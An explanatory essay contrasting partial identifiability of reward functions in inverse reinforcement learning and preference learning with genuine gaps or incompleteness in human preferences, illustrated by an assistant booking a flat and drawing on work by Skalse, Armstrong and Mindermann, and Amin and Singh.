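# Partial identifiability of reward functions versus genuine gaps in preference

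## Two reasons why a person's preference between two options may be unknown

Preference learning infers what a person wants from what they choose or report. Economists use it to estimate how workers value job offers, and AI developers use it to train language models on human judgements. Sometimes it cannot determine which of two options a person prefers, for one of two reasons. The person may have a ranking, but the data so far fit several rankings. Or the person may have no ranking of the two options, in which case more data will not reveal one.

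Computer scientists and econometricians study the lack of information as partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions (numerical descriptions of an agent's goals) fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data of that kind. Philosophers and economists study the missing ranking under names such as incompleteness, incomparability and incommensurability. A preference gap is a pair of options where the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A learner may be unable to tell a preference gap from a lack of information.

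### A flat for Ana

Ana has asked a software assistant to book her a flat. Each flat has one score for quiet and one for commute, where a higher commute score means a shorter journey. Flat A scores (8, 2) and flat B scores (2, 8). Flat A+ scores (8.5, 2.5), slightly better than A on both. Ana is the principal, the person whose preferences the learner, here the assistant, is trying to find out and serve.

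A utility function gives each option a number, and a higher number means that the person likes the option more. Ana's utility is a weighted average of the two scores:

u(flat) = w × quiet + (1 − w) × commute

The assistant knows only that the weight w is between 0.3 and 0.7. Two quite different facts about Ana could explain that range.

In case one, Ana has a single fixed w, say 0.62, that the assistant does not know. In case two, she has a range of weightings rather than a single w. She finds every w between 0.3 and 0.7 a fair way to balance quiet against the commute, and she prefers one flat to another only when every w in that range gives it the higher utility. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes hard choices similarly, with the example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. A traveller may reasonably give slightly more weight to Lisbon's good value or to Barcelona's architecture,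 and the two weightings lead to opposite choices.

In both cases, flat A has utility 2 + 6w and flat B has utility 8 − 6w, so A has the higher utility exactly when w is above 0.5.

| w | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

In case one, the assistant can be sure that Ana prefers A only if A is ahead at every w she might have. Neither flat is ahead at every such w, so the assistant has to leave them unranked. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe decision-support methods that follow this rule, calling one option "necessarily preferred" to another when it comes out ahead under every model that the person's statements leave open. In case two, the assistant runs the same check over the same range and again gets no ranking. But now the check is Ana's own criterion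 for preferring a flat, and economists call her set of weightings a multi-utility representation of her preferences.

Some comparisons come out the same at every w in the range. A flat with scores (3, 4) has a better commute than A, but A has the higher utility throughout the range: 3.8 against 3.7 at w = 0.3, with a lead that grows as w increases. So A ranks above that flat in both cases. Two flats can therefore be ranked even when one is quieter and the other has the better commute. Wang makes the general point that incommensurability is a relation among options, not among the objectives behind them.

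The two cases differ in how much the assistant has left to learn. In case one, w = 0.62, so flat A is worth 5.72 to Ana and flat B is worth 4.28. She prefers A, but the assistant doesn't know that. If it asks her and she truthfully picks A, it can rule out every w up to 0.5, and it then knows that she also prefers A+ to B. In case two, an assistant that knows the range already knows Ana's whole preference over these flats. It might be unsure about the ends of the range (whether one is 0.3 or 0.35, for example), and further questions could help, but any range with 0.5 strictly inside it leaves A and B unranked.

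Cailloux and Destercke call incompleteness epistemic when the ranking is complete but someone's description of it is partial, and ontic when the preferences themselves are incomplete. They think the difference matters in practice, partly because the same observation supports different conclusions. Suppose Ana is offered both flats and takes A. Leaving ties and mistakes aside, the assistant can conclude in case one that w is above 0.5. In case two it can conclude only that she does not prefer B to A, which it already knew.

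The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* classifies incomplete rankings slightly differently, by how they could become complete. There may be exactly one way to complete a ranking, because a complete ranking already exists and observation or reflection would uncover it. This is case one, except that the entry also includes people who have yet to discover their own ranking. There may be several ways to complete it, with nothing yet to determine which. Or completing it may be impossible, and the entry's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Case two covers both of these last possibilities. Ana might one day settle on a definite weight, or she might never do so, but on the day of the booking there is no ranking for the assistant to find.

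### From choices to a reward function

Booking a flat is a single decision. Much of the technical work on preference learning concerns sequences of decisions, and the usual model of those is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it from six ingredients:

- a set of states that the environment can be in
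- a set of actions open to the agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a probability distribution over starting states
- a reward function R, which gives a number to each step (a state, an action and the state that follows)
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the model, the agent chooses a policy that maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ is the reward for the second, and so on.

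Ana's problem fits this model as a single step, in which case reward and utility are the same. It also fits as an endless stay in which each day brings a reward equal to the flat's utility. If γ is 0.9, the stay is worth ten times the daily reward. At w = 0.62, that is 57.2 for A and 42.8 for B, and the ranking is unchanged.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In typical uses described by Kang (2026) in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, a health economist studies physicians' treatment decisions to learn how they trade risk against benefit, and an engineer studies recordings of expert drivers. In each case, the log contains states, actions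 and next states, but no rewards, so the learner has to infer them.

The assistant usually cannot infer a unique reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that several reward functions will often fit even infinite data. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the data so far; for Ana in case one, it contains one function for each w from 0.3 to 0.7. Skalse and colleagues also point out that the ambiguity may do no harm. If the assistant only had to choose between A and the flat with scores (3, 4), it could book A without learning w.

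A learner can also ask a person which of two options is better and fit a reward function to many such reports. This method is called learning from pairwise comparisons, and developers commonly use it to collect human feedback on language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the person prefers the second answer.

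People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the learner needs a model of how rewards turn into answers. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 100 to both leaves every probability the same, so a learner can identify only reward differences from comparisons, as Liu and colleagues note. If Ana's utilities are the rewards, the difference at w = 0.62 is 1.44 in favour of A, and the formula gives a probability of about 81% that she picks A. This probability is 50% at w = 0.5 and about 8% at w = 0.3. A learner can also use the formula to estimate w from Ana's choices. If she picks A 81 times out of 100 when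 asked independently each time, the best estimate of the difference is about 1.45, which puts w at about 0.62.

The method works in case one, at least under its own assumptions, but its formula has no value for case two. Every probability it can produce corresponds to a difference in reward, and 50% corresponds to a tie. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lists four answers that a person might want to give when comparing two options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Standard methods allow the first two and at most the third. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, which generally come from forced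 choices, where the person must pick one option.

Forced choices make case two hard to detect. If Ana has a gap in her preferences but must pick, the record of her choice will look like any other. Wang lists three possible explanations for a single observed choice of Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the cities incommensurable and picked arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. An observer cannot tell which from the choice alone.

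Letting people answer "incomparable" would help, but it would not remove the problem. Drago and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason for that answer. The first is incomplete data, an ambiguous request or some irrationality in the person. The second is a conflict that the person sees between the options themselves. Only the second is a gap in the sense of case two.

### Completeness, indifference and the sweetening test

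The assumption that rules out case two is called completeness. A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that the person is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that A ≻ B or A ∼ B. Preferences are complete when, for any two options A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds, so that A ≻ B, B ≻ A, or A ∼ B is always true. A preference gap is a pair of options for which none of these three is true.

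Completeness is convenient in theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that people often manage without it. Someone who must choose one of five objects and knows which is best doesn't need to rank the other four.

Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse, since in both the person has no preference. The sweetening test separates them by slightly improving one option and comparing the new version with the other option. If Ana is indifferent between A and B, and prefers the improved version A+ to A, she should prefer A+ to B, because any improvement breaks a tie. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, she was not indifferent between A and B.

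With the numbers above, suppose Ana is in case one with a weight of exactly 0.5. Then A and B are worth 5 each, A+ is worth 5.5, and she prefers A+ to B. In case two, she prefers A+ to A because it is worth 0.5 more at every w. But B beats A+ by 6.2 to 4.3 at w = 0.3, and A+ beats B by 6.7 to 3.8 at w = 0.7, so she has no preference between A+ and B, and the pair A and B is a gap.

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, turns this test into a definition. A person lacks a preference between X and Y if they would not reliably choose either one. They are indifferent if that lack of preference is sensitive to every sweetening and every souring (a change for the worse), and they have a gap if it survives at least one. A person is indifferent between two identical envelopes with three dollar bills in each, since one more bill in either would decide the matter. They probably have a gap between a career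 as an accountant and a career as a clown. At some pair of salaries they would have no preference between the two, and an extra dollar on one salary would not create one.

Philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement argument, a name Ruth Chang gave it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the version for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

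A gap can persist after a small sweetening but disappear after a large one. If flat A kept its quiet score of 8 and its commute score rose from 2 to 5.5, its utility would be above B's at every w in the range, and Ana would prefer it even in case two. Testing her with that flat could lead us to mistake her gap for indifference. A preference for the sweetened option is therefore weak evidence of indifference unless the improvement is very small.

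The test can also err in the other direction. It assumes a form of transitivity, that if A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B, then A+ ≻ B. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives a reason to doubt this. In a line of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anybody can taste the difference between the first and the last. Similarly, Ana might have a single weight, w = 0.475, but not notice differences in utility smaller than 0.4. Flat A is worth 4.85 to her, B 5.15 and A+ 5.35, so she notices that A+ is better than A but cannot tell either of them from B. She would appear to have a gap in her preferences, even though all her answers come from one complete set of utilities.

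The test also requires Ana to make the comparisons herself. In case one, the assistant does not know w. A+ is ahead of B only when w is above 11/24, or about 0.46, so the assistant cannot rank A+ and B, just as it cannot rank A and B. It can conclude only that A+ is above A. A preference gap would produce the same pattern, even though Ana has no gap. An assistant that ran the test on its own beliefs would therefore mistake its ignorance of w for a gap in her preferences.

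The example raises three questions. First, how do the two cases differ, if the set of utility functions and the rule for deriving a ranking from it can be the same in both? Second, what do more queries achieve in each case, if an answer can shrink the range in case one but may record only that Ana had to pick in case two? Third, what does it mean when the expected value of information (how much better, on average, the assistant's best decision becomes once it has heard the answer) is zero? This value can be zero even when the person has a ranking to report, so a zero does not establish a real gap. For example, the assistant that had to choose between A and the flat with scores (3, 4) had no use for an answer, although Ana's preference there was perfectly clear.

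## How behaviour leaves a reward function undetermined

In case one, a few good questions would be enough to determine Ana's weight w, largely because the assistant already knows that her utility is a weighted average of two scores. A learner without such a formula has to consider every possible reward function. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible given each of the common kinds of data.

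### What a learner can find out at best

Their framework starts from a true reward function R*, which the learner cannot see. A data source is a function f that turns a reward function into data. If the learner watches Ana act, f(R*) is her policy. If it asks her to compare options, f(R*) is the complete record of her answers, including how often she gives each one. With unlimited data, the learner knows f(R*) exactly, but it cannot tell which of the reward functions that produce the same data is R*. It settles on one of them, R′, for which f(R′) = f(R*).

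The function f therefore sorts all reward functions into classes, with R₁ and R₂ in the same class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Skalse and colleagues call this the invariance partition of f. At best, the learner finds the class that contains R*. This class is the feasible reward set for unlimited data.

Suppose Ana tells the assistant only which of three flats, A, B and C, she likes best. Leaving ties aside, her possible answers divide the reward functions into three classes. The class for A includes some that rank B above C and some that rank C above B, so if she names A, no amount of processing can extract the order of B and C from that answer alone. A full ranking would give six classes, each inside one of the original three.

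For optimal behaviour, the feasible reward set is a region with flat sides, because it is defined by linear inequalities. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each pair's reward by its frequency and adding the results gives r·d, which is proportional to the expected return. A reward function r fits a demonstrator with occupancy d′ when r·d′ ≥ r·d for every occupancy d that the environment permits, and each of these conditions is linear in r. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

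If Ana takes flat A when B is the only alternative, the conditions reduce to r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(A) + r(B) = 1, so r(A) can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5 the flats have equal rewards, so either choice is optimal. A constant reward like this fits any behaviour. Kim and colleagues treat this as a practical problem because an algorithm that accepts any feasible reward may return a useless one.

Their main subject is learning from several imperfect demonstrators. If a demonstrator may fall short of the best possible score by up to ε, the condition loosens to r·d′ ≥ r·d − ε. With ε = 0.1, taking A is compatible with any r(A) from 0.45 to 1. Adding a demonstrator with the same reward function either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. If a second one, with the same ε, takes B, then r(A) must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, which makes the flats nearly equal in reward.

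### Three changes of reward that behaviour can hide

Skalse and colleagues describe the classes by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same, and three of these changes matter most.

Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with Φ = 0 at states where the process ends. If s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, the new reward is

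R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any sequence of states, the Φ(s′) term of each step cancels against the −Φ(s) term of the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every course of action from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Suppose Ana signs a lease and then lives in the flat, with γ = 0.9. Adding 9 to the reward for signing and taking 10 from the reward for living there makes no difference to her, because the 10 comes one step later and counts as 9. Someone who watches her sign leases cannot tell how the reward is divided between the two steps.

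Redistribution over successor states moves reward between the possible results of a single action. It covers every change that keeps the action's expected reward the same:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)]

The expectation is over the next state s′, so an action with two equally likely results could have rewards of 10 and 0, or 5 and 5, with the same expected reward. If a result cannot happen, its reward can be anything.

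Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant: R₂ = c × R₁.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, recall a theorem from their earlier work that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling turns one into the other. As long as the environment stays the same, a learner that confuses two such functions loses no information that could affect a decision.

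### What each kind of data leaves open

Optimal behaviour leaves the most open. A learner that sees which actions are best in every state cannot detect any of the three changes, and it cannot tell how much worse the other actions are either. The exact condition is that R₂ fits the same optimal behaviour as R₁ when some function Ψ on states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the best return available from s under R₂. This result assumes that the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Without that assumption, an action that the person never takes might still be optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour.

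Noisy behaviour reveals more about a reward function than optimal behaviour does. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β controls how reliably the agent picks better actions. For a single choice between two options with β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q of every action in a state, which does not affect the probabilities, and redistribution does not affect Q at all. Skalse and colleagues prove that every other change to the reward function changes the behaviour. For example, if all of Ana's rewards doubled, her probability of picking A at w = 0.62 would rise from 81% to about 95%. The learner has to know β to use this difference, since doubling β would have the same effect.

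In a close relative of this model, the agent maximizes its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits such an agent's policy π:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

The policy and the function ν can vary with time. At the end ν is zero, but otherwise it can be any function on states, and each choice gives exactly one reward function. In a single decision, ν is the constant that can be added to both rewards without changing the choice probabilities.

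Kang describes how econometricians deal with this freedom by choosing one action in each state and setting its reward in advance. The policy, the discount rate and the transition probabilities then determine all the other rewards. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the chosen action is replacing the engine, and the analyst supplies its cost. The method yields a unique reward function, but part of it comes from the analyst rather than the behaviour.

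Comparisons between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) can reveal more. Suppose a person compares fragments of any length under the Bradley-Terry model, including a single step against an empty fragment with a return of zero. If the person picks the step with probability P, its reward is (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)), so the learner can recover the reward of every step that can occur. If the person compares only whole trajectories from the start, some shaping remains possible, provided Φ has the same value at every starting state.

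| Data | Shaping | Redistribution | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | open | open | open |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour, β known | open | open | settled |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, β known | partly open | settled | settled |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, β known | settled | settled | settled |
| Exact preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | partly open | settled | open |

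Rewards for steps that cannot occur remain undetermined in every row. Comparisons remove the ambiguity from redistribution because the person sees how each trajectory turned out and can compare one that ended well with one that ended badly.

Noisy comparisons of fragments contain more information than perfectly consistent ones. If Ana always picks the better option, the learner finds out the order of the options but not the size of the differences. If she makes more mistakes when the options are close, the learner can also infer the size of the differences from how often she makes them. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. People's real mistakes may not follow the formula, so the entries for noisy comparisons are a theoretical limit that a practical learner should expect to fall short of.

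### When the ambiguity matters

Whether an ambiguity does harm depends on the decision. Let g map a reward function to the decision the learner would make with it. The ambiguity is harmless when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so that every reward function in the class leads to the same decision. It was harmless for the assistant that had to choose between A and the flat with scores (3, 4).

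Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish learning a reward function to imitate someone from learning it to understand their actual preferences. A wrong reward function is acceptable for copying an expert driver as long as it helps with the copying, but it is a failure when the aim is to find out what Ana wants, even if it reproduces everything she has done so far.

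Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment. The main exception is consistent, noise-free comparison of trajectory fragments. Suppose a person ranks outcome X above a safe outcome and the safe outcome above Y. The rewards for X, the safe outcome and Y could be 10, 7 and 0, or 10, 2 and 0. A gamble with equal chances of X and Y is worth 5 in both cases, so the optimal policy would choose the safe outcome under the first set of rewards and the gamble under the second.

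Other ambiguities are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a person can take a safe action with a reward of 7, or a risky action that leads to state X or state Y with equal chance. Reward 1 gives 10 in X and 0 in Y, while Reward 2 gives 5 in either state. The risky action has an expected reward of 5 under both, so the person takes the safe action. Noisy choices don't separate the two reward functions either, since with β = 1 the person takes the safe action 88% of the time under both. But if the chance of X rises above 70%, the risky action becomes the better choice under Reward 1 and remains the worse choice under Reward 2.

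| Chance of X | Risky action, reward 1 | Risky action, reward 2 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

At 0.9, a person with reward 1 should take the risk and a person with reward 2 should not. A learner that observed only the original choices has no basis for either recommendation. If it picks the wrong reward function, the person loses 2.

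The loss could be much larger, because the original behaviour does not limit how far apart the rewards for X and Y can be. A reward of 123.75 for X and −113.75 for Y also averages 5 at even odds, but it makes the risky action worth 100 when the chance of X is 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the probabilities change, the class contains a reward function that gives the action any chosen expected reward. They conclude that behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee good decisions in another, even if the two differ only slightly.

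Changing the format of the reward function does not supply the missing information, although observing the person in a suitably different environment might. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the result, redistribution is impossible. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is an assumption about the person, which may or may not be warranted. In the example, it would select reward 2 by ruling out that the person cares whether X or Y happens. If X and Y are instead treated as states that give their rewards one step later, shaping brings the ambiguity back. Setting Φ(X) = 5 and Φ(Y) = −5 turns rewards of 10 and 0 into rewards of 5 and 5, and leaves the expected value of the risky action unchanged at even odds.

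### Goals and errors

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how rewards turn into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A learner that knows the person's policy π has to find a pair with p(R) = π.

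Any reward function is consistent with an observed policy π, because some planner ignores the reward function it is given and always returns π. If Ana takes flat A, she may prefer A and choose well, prefer B and reliably choose what she likes least, or care about neither and act from habit. Watching her in more environments need not help, since a person who always picks the worst option will do so in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem on corrupted rewards to show that caution offers little protection. Whatever policy the learner follows, its loss under some candidate reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

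The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and they find that this favours the wrong pairs. Applying p to R gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
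- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

If a planner p and a reward function R together fit a person's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that acts on any reward function as p would act on its negative. Describing the reversed pair takes hardly any extra code, so preferring simpler explanations does not distinguish the person's goals from their exact opposite.

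The argument about opposites is a proof, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a human is much more complex than the absurd ones, but their evidence for this is qualitative. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even without the conjecture, simplicity alone would not be enough to find the right pair.

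Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and errors, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model also contains one, that a person is more likely to choose the option they prefer, which rules out the possibility that Ana tends to pick what she likes least.

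### When the model of behaviour is wrong

A learner that assumes a model of behaviour can also go wrong because the model may be false. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate consider a learner that assumes a model f, while the person, whose reward function is R*, follows a model g. The learner finds a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R*). They measure the error in R′ on a scale from 0, when R′ and R* rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Most pairs of reward functions score about 0.5.

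Some mistakes are harmless. For example, a learner that assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person gets the scale of the rewards wrong but still ranks policies correctly.

A mistake about the discount rate is more dangerous. Suppose a person can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or by way of s₁. At a discount rate of 0.90, adding 900 to the reward for the step into s₁ and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the step out of it has no effect on behaviour. At 0.91, the same change makes the detour worse by 10. A learner that assumes 0.90 will treat the two reward functions as interchangeable, even if the person's real rate is 0.91 and the two functions favour different routes. A smaller mismatch can produce the same effect if the changes to the rewards are larger. Skalse and Abate prove that the error can reach 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the two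 rates are.

Mistakes about the environment have a similar effect through redistribution. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a grid with slippery ground, where a move to the right takes it directly right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for each of these results, and another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal step. Both give an average reward of 1 for moving right on slippery ground. On firm ground, where the agent always goes straight, the first gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1.

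Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. Ana picks A about 53% of the time with w = 0.51 and about 47% with w = 0.49, so an observer whose estimate is off by six percentage points could get her ranking backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. Ana would lose little from this mistake, since the flats differ by only 0.12 in utility, but a measure based only on the ranking would count it as a complete reversal.

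These worst-case theorems show that a very wrong reward function can fit, but not that a learner will usually pick it. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower set of candidate reward functions might avoid some of the problems, as long as it still includes the true one. Their longer study also mentions experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, but better models reduced them. So improving the model seems worthwhile, even without a general guarantee.

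Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, but this is probably wrong for humans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive behavioural research that favours hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight is 1/(1 + kt). In the paper's example, k is 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining and exercising beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

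Someone who joins and then goes home has paid 1 for a membership they don't use. A learner that assumes exponential discounting might infer that the person enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. It is not obvious what "correct" should mean here, since the person ranks exercising above going home before joining and below it afterwards. This is still not a preference gap, because at each moment the person has a definite ranking that comes from a single reward function.

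### The assumption that a true reward function exists

All of these results assume that a reward function R* exists. Skalse and colleagues ask how much of it the data reveal, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a learner can separate it from the person's mistakes. Every candidate reward function ranks A above B, ranks B above A, or makes them equal, so no candidate leaves the two unranked, however large the class of candidates is.

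In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate discuss agents whose reward function allows more than one policy. They mainly suggest assuming that such an agent has a fixed way of breaking ties between policies it considers equivalent. This assumption handles indifference but not a gap in preference, because a person with a gap does not consider the options equivalent.

If Ana is in case two, no single reward function in the class describes her, although a set of them might. A learner that assumes R* exists will keep searching for one. If she chooses flat A one day and flat B the next, the learner can treat the flats as nearly equal, as with the two demonstrators above, or treat one choice as a mistake.

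## When more queries and new environments settle the reward

Suppose Ana is in case one, so there is a true reward function for the assistant to find. The data so far may fit many reward functions, but the assistant can ask more questions or watch her choose in new circumstances. How much this helps depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

### What a new environment can reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One of these, representational ambiguity, arises because the same goals can be written in different units. If the rewards of four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent would act the same way under either list. Amin and Singh study rewards that depend only on the state the agent reaches, and prove that two such reward functions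 lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when they differ only in scale and offset. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it does not affect any choice, so the learner can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Potential shaping does not appear here because it makes the reward for a step depend on the state the agent leaves.

Experimental ambiguity, by contrast, arises when two reward functions predict the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but different behaviour in some other environment. For example, changing the chance that the risky action leads to X rather than Y separates reward functions that predict the same behaviour at even odds.

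A constant reward fits any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out. A learner that always recognized agents with a constant reward would therefore have to misjudge some agents with real preferences. Amin and Singh require a correct answer only when the true reward is not constant. Their method will attribute goals to an agent that has none and acts arbitrarily.

### How experiments shrink the feasible set

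In this framework, an experiment consists of an environment and the optimal policy π that the learner observes there. In every state, the action that the agent takes must be worth at least as much as each alternative a. If R is the list of rewards, P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a contains those under a, the condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ adds up discounted future rewards, and the first bracket compares the observed action with a. The learner knows everything in the formula except R, so each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards. A new experiment adds inequalities, and the feasible set becomes the set of reward functions that satisfy both the old and the new ones.

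In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a grid always walks to square x by a shortest path. Square y might have no reward, or it might have a smaller reward than x that the agent collects on the way. After the learner moves the walls, the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4 steps away. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent stays at its destination and the other squares give no reward. Then 0.9⁴R(y) ≥ 0.9¹¹R(x), so the reward of y is at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the reward of x.

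A learner that can design any environment needs few of them. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best and worst states. It pairs the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to the other. One environment can contain this choice for every pair, so each round halves the number of candidates. Finding the best of d states takes about log₂ d rounds, and finding the worst takes about the same number.

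The algorithm then compares every other state with a gamble. The agent can stay in state s or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The best state has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, so R(s) is at least p if the agent stays and at most p if it gambles. If the true reward is 0.7, the agent stays at p = 0.5, gambles at 0.75 and stays at 0.625, so after three rounds R(s) lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Each round halves the interval, so reaching a precision of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) rounds.

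The number of environments therefore grows only as log(d/ε). With d = 64 states and a precision of ε = 0.01, the algorithm needs 6 + 6 + 7 = 19 environments. The algorithm observes the agent's choice in every state of each environment, so a person who answered the same questions one at a time would face more than 500 of them. The method also assumes that the person evaluates gambles by their expected reward.

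### Learning from mazes

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for a learner to offer arbitrary environments, so they also study a learner that must choose from a fixed collection. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of the feasible set, observes the agent there and repeats. They prove that the algorithm needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to guarantee almost the same reduction in volume.

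They tested the algorithm in simulation on a 10-by-10 grid where the learner could add and remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest gap between any square's true and estimated reward. With a single maze, the best error was above 5, even after they tried many mazes and settings. After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm had reduced the error to 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had reduced it to 0.97, a level the greedy algorithm reached after only 16 mazes.

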